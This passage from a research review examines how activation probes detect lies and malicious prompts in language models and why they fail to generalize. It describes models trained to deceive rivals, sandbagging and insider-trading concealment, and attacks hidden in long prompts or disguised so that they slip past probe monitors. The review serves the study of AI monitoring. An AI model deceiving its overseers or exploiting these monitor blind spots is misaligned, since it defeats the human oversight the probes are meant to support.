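The last column is only a rough ceiling, because that probe read activations from a follow-up question about whether the reply had been deceptive. But it does show that the model's activations distinguish lies from honest replies in all four settings. In the bottom row, the transferred probe is an inverted decoder at both depths, and with its standard threshold it caught at most 1 percent of the lies. One possible reason is that these lies are a kind of refusal, while the honest replies admit to dangerous knowledge, so a probe that responds to improper content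 would score the honest replies higher. In the row above, the probe is better than chance at the first depth and worse at the second, so a developer who tested only one layer could draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

More flexible detectors have had the same problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained whole language models to answer whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on others, and combining more datasets did not help. A detector trained on one kind of false claim of inability worked on another, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Surface similarity predicted transfer better than the researchers' own categories of lie did. The researchers also had trouble deciding what counted as a lie, and a second round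 of checking changed about a quarter of the labels.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, took more care to establish what the models believed, training 13 reasoning models to lie and verifying their beliefs in their written reasoning. When a prompt elicited the lies, all four detectors in the study did better on more capable models, across 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Two of the detectors were activation probes, and both were much less accurate on the models trained to lie. Only a language model that read the written reasoning remained strong, with an accuracy of 0.82 when lies and honest replies count equally. Cooney attributes part of that result to the verification, which favoured models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning.

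## Probes fitted to confounded labels, and attempts at repair

A probe that scores below chance on a new kind of lie may have learned a different variable from the one its builders intended. Two variables can rise together, as redness and sugar did in the grocer's apples. In the extreme case, they take the same value on every training example, so training a probe on one also trains it on the other. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a game in which a truth probe gets almost everything backwards.

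### A game with allies and rivals

The system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and tell a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the code that links letters to values changes from trial to trial, so a probe can't succeed just by predicting the letter. There are four cases:

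| Speaker | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The bit and the prescribed answer are identical for allies and opposite for rivals. A probe trained only on allies could be tracking either, and if it tracks the prescribed answer, it will rank the rival trials in the wrong order for truth. On rival trials, its AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to 1, because swapping the labels turns every correctly ranked pair into a wrongly ranked one. A probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for truth therefore has an AUROC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer, and the low score alone is not evidence that the model has stopped representing the truth.

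Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for playing the game well until it lied to rivals on every trial in the evaluation. The probes used the residual stream at the last position of the prompt. At the final layer, probes trained on allies averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals across three training runs of the model. Probes trained on allies and rivals together had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same trials. In four other reward-trained versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, probes trained on allies scored at most 0.056 on rivals, and probes trained on both again scored 1.000.

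The formula that Bürger and colleagues proposed for negated statements also fits this game if the secret bit replaces truth and the speaker's role replaces negation. The decoder inverts when the part of the code that reverses with the role is stronger than the part that doesn't. Probes trained on allies ranked the rival trials perfectly at some earlier layers and inverted only in later layers, where the model is closer to answering and may represent the answer more strongly.

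### What training on both contexts adds

The secret bit is the exclusive or of the prescribed answer and the speaker's role, so a linear probe can't recover it from those two variables alone. The probes trained on both contexts must have used a code for the bit itself or a nonlinear mixture of the two variables. But their training data included labelled rival trials, so their perfect score shows only that the bit can be decoded in conditions they were trained on. They also had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers of examples.

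The prompt states the bit, so the probes might also have been reading a copy of it. In a harder version of the game, the model has to work out the bit from the lengths of two queues and a rule such as "the overflow bit is 1 if P is holding fewer than Q". In Gemma, a probe trained on both contexts could read a stated bit by layer 4, but in the harder version it stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers. This makes direct copying unlikely in the harder version, but none of the models reliably deceived rivals there.

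The model may not use the direction that the successful probe found. When Jayabahu added this direction to the activations of a reward-trained Gemma model, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

### Explanations that failed

Jayabahu first found a difference between models trained to deceive and models told to deceive, but it did not appear in pairs of models that played equally well. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on allies scored 0.000 on rivals after reward training but at least 0.985 when the model was only following an instruction. The instructed model was also a worse player, lying to rivals on only 73.5 percent of trials, so the difference in scores may not be evidence that reward training teaches a model to hide the truth. In eight pairs of Gemma and Qwen models that played perfectly with or without reward training, the probe scored 0.000 on both members of every pair.

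A second hypothesis was that probes invert more when a model deceives more often or is more confident. Neither quantity correctly ranked the models by how much their probes inverted. An instructed Mistral model lied to rivals every time, yet its probe did not invert (AUROC 0.970). That model told allies the truth only 53 percent of the time, so it had not learned to treat allies and rivals correctly. Two reward-trained models gave rivals the same value whatever the bit was, which made about half of their answers false, and their probes did not invert either. Every model that almost always told allies the truth and lied to rivals had an inverted probe, but so did an instructed Gemma model that lied to rivals on only 80 percent of trials.

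Retraining the probe for each comparison caused a further problem. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 differently worded instructions and trained a new probe on the ally trials for each. The AUROCs on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some wordings had reversed the model's code. A single probe trained under one other wording scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. For one wording, the retrained and fixed probes both scored perfectly on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986. A researcher who retrains a probe at every model checkpoint could therefore mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model.

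However, a fixed probe is not always better. One trained on stated bits scored 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit, but a retrained probe reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting both scores.

### When harmful prompts share a phrasing

The game was designed to make two labels coincide, but labels can also coincide by accident in ordinary datasets. To train a probe to detect malicious prompts, researchers often take the malicious examples from one collection and the harmless ones from another. Any consistent difference between the collections, such as length or phrasing, then predicts the label just as accurately as harmfulness does.

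In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes of this kind on seven open models. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections, but caught only 0 to 43 percent of malicious prompts from two other collections. They still labelled 79 to 95 percent of new harmless prompts correctly, so they were biased towards "harmless". Each of these test sets contained only one class, so we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the problem was a bad direction or a bad threshold.

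A second experiment gives better evidence that the probes had learned phrasing. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63 to 92 percent of these harmless prompts as malicious. After GPT-4o rephrased the prompts without changing their meaning, the probes labelled 83 to 100 percent of them correctly. Part of this improvement could come from GPT-4o's style, if it resembles that of the harmless training examples.

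Single words also misled the probes, which flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process". A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original collections, so performance on those collections could not establish whether a probe had learned anything deeper. When asked directly, however, three of the models classified at least 96 percent of prompts correctly.

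To make their cyberattack probes less easily misled by words, Kramár and colleagues trained them on harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Their preferred probe flagged 6.7 percent of new requests of this type, while a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash classifier flagged 14.1 percent.

### Long prompts and disguised attacks

Attacks hidden in very long prompts caused the largest failures in the same study. The researchers made the test prompts by surrounding a request with code from public repositories, and the harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A 900-token attack request in 900,000 tokens of code contributes only 0.1 percent of an average over all tokens, so a probe that averages this way will miss the attack even if it scores the request itself correctly.

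An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token in the average, but on long prompts the many harmless tokens can still outweigh the harmful ones. The preferred probe computes this weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. A more extreme design keeps the highest single-token scores.

| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks disguised by Gemini missed |
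|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Highest single tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% | 0.8% | 3.9% |

Training on long prompts worked but took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones. The ten-token method did almost as well without any long prompts in training, so most of the failure came from the averaging. The model's representation of harmful requests apparently carried over to long prompts. Using only the highest-scoring individual tokens caught the most attacks but falsely flagged almost half of the harmless long prompts, since a million tokens offer many chances for one to score high by accident.

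Every probe except the one trained on long prompts was trained without long prompts or either kind of disguised attack. The researchers used the test results to choose their preferred design, so the test was not completely blind. Every attack concerned cybersecurity, so the test held out formats but not kinds of harm. The ten-token probe was trained on data that included conversations of several turns but still missed 26 percent of the attacks that developed over such conversations, so covering a condition in training does not guarantee good detection there.

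### Restricting what a probe can learn

Researchers have tried to keep deception probes from relying on accidental features by limiting the directions the probes can use. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had models answer questions in eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged the activations for each role and found the directions along which the roles differed most. They then described each test example by its position along the top three directions and trained a probe on only those three numbers.

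The test sets were five collections of deceptive and honest replies and five of sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies. In Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, probes trained on one collection and tested on another usually did better with the three role directions than with the full activations. The gains were largest where transfer had been poor. Some probes got worse at classifying new examples from their own training collection, as one would expect if they could no longer use features specific to that collection.

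The method did not help probes generalize in a larger model. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (*The Geometry of Lies*, 2026) rebuilt the roles for Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on six sets of lies, most of them from Liars' Bench. On sets they were not trained on, probes on the three directions had an average AUROC of 0.639, compared with 0.732 for probes on the full activations.

A simpler use of the roles worked better. The difference between the average activations of the deceptive and honest roles gives a single persona direction, and a probe restricted to this direction can learn only a sign and a scale from its training data. The probe's average score was 0.832, which rose to 0.916 when Al Zami and colleagues added ten roles about knowing or not knowing an answer. With these roles added, the probe also beat full-activation probes on Mistral and Gemma models, but on Qwen it scored 0.453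 and the full-activation probe scored 0.559.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for useful directions in the training data itself. They trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B only on role-playing scenarios. Their tests covered concealed insider trading and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of one's abilities. They first reduced the activations to the 100 directions of greatest variation (the principal components) in the role-playing data. Then they compared ways of choosing a few of these:

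| Directions available to the probe | Report on insider trading | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All dimensions of the activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with labelled test-set examples | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| 100 components, weights trained on the test set's own kind | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The third row shows that a probe can learn good weights from role-playing data alone if we know which components to keep. On average, 14 or 15 components were enough. The probe's own weights are a poor way to choose them, because keeping the most heavily weighted components gave no improvement over using all the dimensions.

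For the second row, Yoo and Skapars gave a language model the role-playing examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, and had it describe the contrast and rate how well the contrast would generalize. This method used no data from the new kinds of deception. It recovered 78 percent of the possible gain on insider trading, but only 25 percent on sandbagging. In another insider-trading test, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little to gain. The results come from one model and one training set, so it isn't clear how often descriptions would lead to the right components.

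### A probe for each kind of deception

If deception has several codes, a developer could train one probe for each. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 9B using pairs of instructions, one to be honest and one to be deceptive. The model processed the same factual statement after each instruction, and the probe learned to identify which instruction preceded the statement. The pairs covered 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and dishonesty under pressure.

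Across ten test sets, the probe with the standard instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, which the researchers chose using examples from three of the test sets, reached 0.721. Choosing the best probe separately for each test set gave 0.797. On a set of lies told under pressure about facts the model knew, AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697.

Picking the best of many probes after seeing the results exaggerates the gain. Natarajan and colleagues checked for this by choosing the best probe on half of each test set and ranking all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first again in 45 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent expected by chance, so part of the gain is real. A developer would still need labelled examples of the new kind of lie to choose the probe.

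Knowing only the type of deception helps less. When the researchers generated new scenarios for each of the 16 types, the probe built for that type ranked in the top three for eight types and beat the standard probe for 12.

The instruction-pair method has its own confounded label. Jayabahu works out how often "the instruction was deceptive" and "the answer was false" agree when a model writes its own answers in situations where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie:

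agreement = ½ · [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Here d_honest and d_deceptive are the shares of false answers under the two instructions. If a model always obeys, the agreement is 1 and the labels are the same. Llama 3.1 8B gave false answers on 11.8 percent of trials under the honest instruction and 68.8 percent under the deceptive one, so the agreement is 78 percent. In Natarajan and colleagues' training data, the same statement appears under both instructions, so the label is unrelated to whether the statement is true. They interpret the resulting probe as detecting the intent to deceive, but it could also be detecting the instruction to deceive.

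In one of their examples, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson had instructions to protect the company's reputation. It truthfully answered a question about software problems with the 737 MAX, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. A probe trained on instructions about overt lies classified it correctly.

### Lies and honest denials in the same words

Part of the wider persona direction's advantage came from the Liars' Bench set on hazardous knowledge. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies in this set are denials, while most honest replies claim knowledge. Checking only whether a reply is a denial gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using the model's activations. Several of the ten added roles were people who say they don't know something, so the wider direction could have gained by detecting denials.

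To test this, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the replies that read "I do not know the answer.", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. On these replies, the wider persona direction scored 0.721. Random directions scored as high as 0.733, so the persona direction had mostly tracked the wording. Random directions probably score this high because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions.

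The researchers then built a direction for knowledge itself from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They inserted the same denial after each question. The denial is false for the answerable questions and true for the others, so the difference between the average activations can't come from the words of the reply. This direction scored 0.793 on the identical denials in Llama. It also scored clearly above the random range in Mistral (0.840) and narrowly above it in Qwen, but not in Gemma, where only 34 lies were available.

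The knowledge direction may still depend on the questions. A text classifier separated the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones with 95 percent accuracy, so the two sets differ in more than whether the model knows the answer. On Llama's identical denials, a probe trained on instruction pairs at the same layer scored 0.779, not significantly lower than the knowledge direction. In Gemma, the knowledge direction was an inverted decoder on a separate collection of lies, usually ranking the two classes in the wrong order (AUROC 0.236).

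### A general variable or more training conditions

Whether a repair found a general variable depends on what its builders already knew about the test condition:

| Repair | What the probe's training left out | What the repair took from the test condition |
|---|---|---|
| Both contexts in training (Jayabahu) | Individual trials only | Labelled rival trials |
| Highest ten-token average (Kramár and colleagues) | Long prompts and disguised attacks | Test results, to choose the design |
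| Three role directions (Mahadik and Skapars) | Every collection but one | Nothing reported |
| Components chosen from descriptions (Yoo and Skapars) | Insider trading and sandbagging | Nothing |
| Components chosen with labels (Yoo and Skapars) | Insider trading and sandbagging | Labelled examples |
| Best probe for each test set (Natarajan and colleagues) | All ten test sets | Labelled examples |
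| Wider persona direction (Al Zami and colleagues) | Every set but one | An earlier failure on hazardous knowledge, which prompted the new roles |

The role directions, the components chosen from descriptions and the wider persona direction were therefore tested on whole kinds of deception without labelled examples of them. But separate sets don't always contain different kinds of lie. Two of the six sets for Llama 3.3 70B, for example, consist of lies that the model was instructed to tell.

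The most direct comparison between a general direction and wider training comes from the same model. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on all the sets except the one under test. Excluding the hazardous-knowledge set, where wording explains so much, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.915 and the wider persona direction had 0.917. Training on varied sets worked about as well as using a direction designed to be general.

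The persona direction beat directions built from random roles, so the choice of roles matters. But a direction built from sycophantic and blunt roles, none of them deceptive, did better on the same sets (0.936). The shared variable may therefore be something broader than lying, such as a manner of speaking common to deceptive and sycophantic roles. More variety in the role-play did not help. A direction built from 150 questions averaged 0.881 on the five benchmark sets, compared with 0.911 for the best single family of questions.

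The hardest test was Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition that included models fine-tuned to lie. Al Zami and colleagues fixed their procedure before looking at the test data and could run it on eight of the ten sets. The main detector they had chosen, the sum of the persona and knowledge directions, averaged an AUROC of 0.657 and would have placed 16th of 30. The persona direction alone scored 0.705. An ordinary probe trained on instruction pairs scored 0.784, which would have placed fifth.

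## Methods and warnings that carry over to language models

Two collections of lies usually differ in several ways, including topic, wording and the reason for lying. When a probe trained on one collection fails on the other, it is hard to tell which difference caused the failure. Bernardi and colleagues avoided this problem in their recordings by using every combination of three variables. Researchers can do the same when testing a truth probe, and prompts are much easier to control than trials with a monkey.

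### Eight conditions for a truth probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a truth probe still works when the model has instructions to deceive. Each prompt contains an instruction (honest or deceptive) and a statement (true or false) on one of two topics, such as cities or inventors. The model has to answer "True" or "False". Each topic contributes the four conditions in this table, which makes eight:

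| Instruction | Statement | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | True | "True" |
| Honest | False | "False" |
| Deceptive | True | "False" |
| Deceptive | False | "True" |

With honest instructions alone, truth and the prescribed answer always match, so a probe's accuracy can't show which one it tracks. Across all eight conditions, they agree in four and disagree in four, so a probe that tracks the prescribed answer will predict truth only at chance.

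In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same materials. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B statements on six topics with a truthful, neutral or deceptive prompt, and trained probes to predict the answer the prompt called for. The answer was highly predictable under all three prompts, and they conclude that the model's knowledge of the facts survives the instruction to deceive. But they trained a separate probe for each prompt, so the scores don't show whether one probe would work across prompts. Within a single prompt, the answer it calls for also determines whether the statement is true, so the probes could have been reading either variable. Training a probe on the truthful prompt and testing it on the deceptive one would help to separate them. The AUROC for truth would be near 1 if the probe read only truth,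 and near 0 if it read only the answer.

The researcher also has to check that the model follows the prompt. In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B's answers about simple affirmative statements were correct 97 percent of the time under the truthful prompt and 10 percent under the deceptive one. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 96 and 92 percent, so it mostly did not follow the instruction to deceive. Even Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly on 32 percent of negated statements under the deceptive prompt. Dropping the trials on which a model doesn't follow the prompt would make its answers match the design, but the remaining statements may be unusual. It is therefore better to report results with and without the dropped trials.

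Every condition needs the same number of examples. If 80 of 100 true statements come with the honest instruction and 80 of 100 false ones with the deceptive instruction, a probe that uses only the instruction can classify truth with 80 percent accuracy. *Multiple partially overlapping neural modules orchestrate conflict processing* describes the same precaution in a decoding study of people, with equal numbers of trials per condition and across tasks. Other features that could predict the label, such as negation and statement length, need balancing too.

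Using the same statements under both instructions keeps their content constant, but it can also let a probe succeed by recognising statements from its training data. This can happen if "Lima is in Peru" appears with the honest instruction in the training set and with the deceptive one in the test set. The researcher therefore has to split the statements as well as the conditions, so that no statement appears in both sets.

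The next step is to compute ordinary decoding accuracy and cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) for all 35 balanced dichotomies, as Zeng and Wang did for their reversal task. With 16 splits per dichotomy, CCGP requires training 560 probes per layer. Truth is one of the 35 dichotomies and the prescribed answer is another. A third puts true statements about cities on the same side as false ones about inventors, and a high CCGP for it would suggest a code for truth that reverses between topics.

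To find the chance range, the researcher recomputes CCGP many times under the geometric null model. Testing 35 dichotomies at each of 32 layers requires 1,120 comparisons. At a 5 percent threshold, about 56 would pass by chance, so the researcher should name the variable of interest in advance and choose the layer using separate data.

Two topics are too few for a claim about truth in general. Six topics would give 24 conditions and 1,352,078 balanced dichotomies, far too many to be worth comparing. Repeating the eight-condition test for each of the 15 pairs of topics is more practical.

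### The choice of held-out conditions

The same activity can make a probe look reliable or useless, depending on which conditions the researcher holds out. Let truth t, instruction i and topic p each be +1 or −1, and let the mean activity be

(t, i, p, 1.3·t·i)

The fourth coordinate follows the prescribed answer more strongly than the first coordinate follows truth. The decoder uses a difference of means. The table gives its scores for true statements in the test conditions, scaled so that the weight on the first coordinate is 1. A positive score is correct for these statements, and false statements get the same scores with the sign reversed. The last column shows the results with independent noise (standard deviation 0.5) added to each coordinate of the test data.

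| Held out | Splits | Score of true statements | Correct without noise | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 1.00 | always | 0.98 |
| One topic | 2 | 1.00 | always | 0.98 |
| One condition per side | 16 | 0.10 to 0.67 | always | 0.57 to 0.90 (average 0.75) |
| One instruction | 2 | −0.69 | never | 0.20 |

If the decoder trains only on honest instructions, the average activity is (1, 1, 0, 1.3) for true statements and (−1, 1, 0, −1.3) for false ones. Half the difference is (1, 0, 0, 1.3), and the threshold is 0. Under a deceptive instruction, a true statement has the activity (1, −1, p, −1.3), so its score is

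1 − 1.3² = 1 − 1.69 = −0.69

The decoder therefore calls every true statement false and every false statement true.

This problem doesn't arise when the researcher holds out one condition per side. Each side has two deceptive conditions, one for each topic, and a split removes at most one of them. The training data therefore always include true and false statements under both instructions, so the decoder learns to rely less on the unreliable fourth coordinate. Its weight there shrinks from 1.3 to at most 0.43, and it classifies the held-out conditions correctly in all 16 splits. In one split, the decoder trains on honest instructions for both topics and deceptive instructions for cities, and is tested on deceptive instructions for inventors. With noise, its accuracy is 0.79, compared with 0.20 when the training data include no deceptive instructions.

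Both results are correct, but they measure different things. The 16 splits test whether a probe works on a new combination of familiar values. A developer who has labels only for honest replies needs to know whether the probe works on a new value, and for that purpose the average over the 16 splits would be badly misleading. The researcher should therefore report the scores for each of the 16 splits and for the four that hold out a whole instruction or topic, including any scores below chance.

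Comparing the dichotomies would also have given a warning in this example. With noise, CCGP is 0.75 for truth and 0.95 for the prescribed answer, so the code for the prescribed answer generalizes better.

A single score below chance needs caution, because holding out an instruction leaves only one pair of true and false conditions per topic. If the code for truth under deception pointed in a random direction for each topic, then with two topics, both would be reversed about a quarter of the time, and with six, all would be reversed about one time in 64.

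### Weak signals and noisy directions

Transfer also depends on how strong the signal is in each condition. Sandhaeger and Siegel point out that a moderate transfer score can come from two partly different codes with strong signals or from identical codes with weak ones. They recommend comparing the score with the one identical codes would produce.

Let a be the vector from the average false statement to the average true one under honest instructions, and let b be the same vector under deceptive instructions. Both are scaled so that the noise is equal in all directions. The signal strengths are a·a and b·b, and the transfer between them is a·b. If a and b have the same direction, the transfer should be

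expected transfer = √( (a·a)(b·b) )

Many studies use the smaller of the two strengths as the reference instead, which works badly when the strengths differ. Suppose a has length 4 and b has length 1, so the strengths are 16 and 1. If the vectors pointed in the same direction, the transfer would be 4. A measured transfer of 2 exceeds the smaller strength, so an analyst using that reference would have no reason to think the codes differ. But 2 is half of 4, so the vectors are 60 degrees apart.

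Noise causes the opposite error by making similar codes look different. Suppose the two codes are identical and have length 1, but estimating each from a few examples adds noise that also has length 1. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the noise will be nearly at right angles to the signal and to the noise in the other estimate. Each estimate then has length √2, and the cosine between them is about 1/(√2·√2) = 0.5, although the true cosine is 1. Sandhaeger and Siegel use a cross-validated measure that multiplies estimates from separate parts of the data, so that the noise cancels on average. The same correction would help with language models, where a low cosine between two directions estimated from small datasets may be due only to noise.

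Their formula does not work for classifier accuracy, which has a ceiling and is not proportional to signal strength. Differences in signal strength can also make a decoder transfer better from one condition to another than the reverse, and analysts have sometimes mistaken this asymmetry for a meaningful feature of the brain. If a probe transfers well from deceptive to honest prompts but poorly the other way, the two codes may still have the same direction. Poor accuracy on deceptive prompts is still a problem for a developer, whatever the cause.

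Brain imaging can also make separate codes look shared, because each sensor picks up signals from many neurons. Sandhaeger and Siegel simulated magnetic recordings from 19 people, with two codes in entirely separate neural sources. When the sources were 50 millimetres apart and the signal strength was realistic, about 70 percent of the simulated experiments showed significant transfer. Averaging over people did not remove the error because the codes had the same layout in every brain. Transfer was usually far below the level expected for identical codes, so comparing it with that level, as they recommend, would have revealed most of these false positives.

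Researchers who probe a language model can read every coordinate separately, so they don't have this mixing of signals. But they can still mistakenly treat related cases as independent. For example, a thousand statements from one template may share the same accidental feature, and several models trained on similar text may too.

Preprocessing can also create inverted decoders. Researchers often filter slow changes out of brain recordings, and a common type of filter turns a lasting rise in activity into a rise followed by a dip. A decoder trained during the rise and tested during the dip will then score below chance. Sandhaeger and Siegel suspect this explains many published reversals over time. Equalising the averages had a similar effect on the treated data from the memory task with 24 conditions. Before interpreting an inversion in a language model, researchers should repeat the test without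 any step that subtracts an average across conditions.

### Control tasks and random networks

Researchers who study language models developed a check of their own for misleading probe scores. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, were concerned that a probe might learn a task from its training data without revealing anything about the model's representations. They studied probes for parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn such a control task only by memorising the tag for each word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

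| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the large nonlinear probe is nearly as good at memorising random tags. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 and 96.6 percent), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0).

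Shattering dimensionality (SD) also measures how well a decoder does on arbitrary groupings. Neuroscientists treat a high value as a property of the representation, while Hewitt and Liang treat high control accuracy as a warning about the probe. In the digit network, a linear decoder was almost perfect for parity, and SD was 0.96. Subtracting SD from the parity accuracy would give a selectivity of only about 0.04. But the parity code transferred to unseen digits, so low selectivity doesn't rule out a general code.

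*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that a representation cannot contain the information needed for random tags. Its own probe, which prompts the model, scored 74.48 percent on random tags. That score would make it the least selective probe in the study, but another check there indicated the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same random tag.

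Control tasks are still used, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property. That inference is too strong when the labels are confounded. Jayabahu's probes were trained on conditions in which the prescribed answer always matched the secret bit, and they learned the prescribed answer. A control task with random labels would not have revealed this, because the probes were reading a real variable rather than memorising labels.

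A control can be more useful if it preserves the variables that might mislead the probe. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will succeed when researchers insert them into another run. Success depends partly on position in the reasoning, so one control shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model. The equivalent for a truth probe would be to shuffle the truth labels within each combination of instruction and topic.

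It is also useful to test a probe on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in a brain scanner. Standard analyses found places in the fish's brain that seemed to respond to social emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of comparisons. Similarly, a probe predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences better than chance from the activations of a randomly initialised BERT, an early transformer. A random network can still pass on information about which words a sentence contains. If a truth probe works as well on such a network as on the trained one, its success is not evidence of what the model learned.

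### Encoding without use

Even a probe that passes all these checks may be reading information that the model doesn't use. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, criticise what they call the decoder's dictum, the belief that successful decoding is strong evidence of what a pattern of neural activity represents. Neuroscientists often justify it by pointing out that a linear classifier resembles a readout by a single neuron. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they use any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

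In one brain-imaging study, a classifier identified visual motion with 86 percent accuracy from the primary visual cortex and 65 percent from V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion. Fewer than half of the neurons in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion, and the higher accuracy there seems to come from a response bias that V5/MT+ lacks. By the same reasoning, the layer where a truth probe is most accurate may not be the layer where the model uses truth.

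Failure to decode information is also weak evidence that it is absent. In monkeys, researchers could not decode the identity of a face from imaging of brain areas where single neurons strongly encode it. Part of this problem arises because brain imaging averages over many neurons, so it should be less severe in a language model.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) provide a closer parallel in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed the networks for tense, using verbs that the probe had not seen in training. For one recurrent network, the probe was 82.8 percent accurate after the network was trained on the past-tense data, and 82.9 percent accurate after it was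 trained on an equally large set with mixed tenses.

Much of the information came from the networks' pretrained word representations. Without these, the probe's accuracy for tense fell to about 63 percent but was still nearly the same whether or not tense could help with the task. In an artificial task with strings of letters, a probe could also detect a randomly inserted letter. Smaller networks did the task equally well but kept less of this useless information. Current language models are far larger, so they have plenty of capacity for information they don't use.

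This gap remains even when a decoder transfers across conditions. The recurrent networks that learned to stay or shift kept an abstract code for the cue's shape, although they never had to report the shape.

Links to behaviour give better evidence. Ritchie and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged shapes. Two visual areas contained information about the shape, but the information was weaker during mistakes in only one of them. This isn't conclusive, because an area can carry information that correlates with what the brain uses elsewhere. Ritchie and colleagues prefer tests based on a model of how people decide. For example, people recognised objects faster when the brain activity lay further from the classifier's boundary. A researcher could similarly check whether a statement's distance from a truth probe's boundary predicts how strongly the model favours its answer.

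Some uses of a probe don't require such evidence. Ritchie and colleagues compare decoding with brain–machine interfaces, which turn neural activity into movements of a cursor or an artificial limb. Engineers need these devices to work, but don't need to claim that the brain reads its own activity the same way. Similarly, a probe can be useful for monitoring a model even if the model doesn't use the information the probe decodes. However, further training could then change or remove that information without affecting the model's performance, so the developer should test the probe again after every update.

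### From a readable variable to a mechanism

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that researchers who study neural networks are repeating a history that neuroscience has already been through. Neuroscientists first looked for single cells that stood for single objects, then turned to populations of cells, and learned along the way that different claims need different evidence. Hu and colleagues turn these lessons into five principles:

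- Treat the choice of what to study (a neuron, a direction or a circuit) as a hypothesis.
- Distinguish information that a network represents from information that it uses.
- Distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does.
- Work out how the parts depend on one another.
- Check what stays the same across conditions and networks, and revise the original hypothesis if necessary.

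They add that every one of these inferences depends on how the researchers made their measurements.

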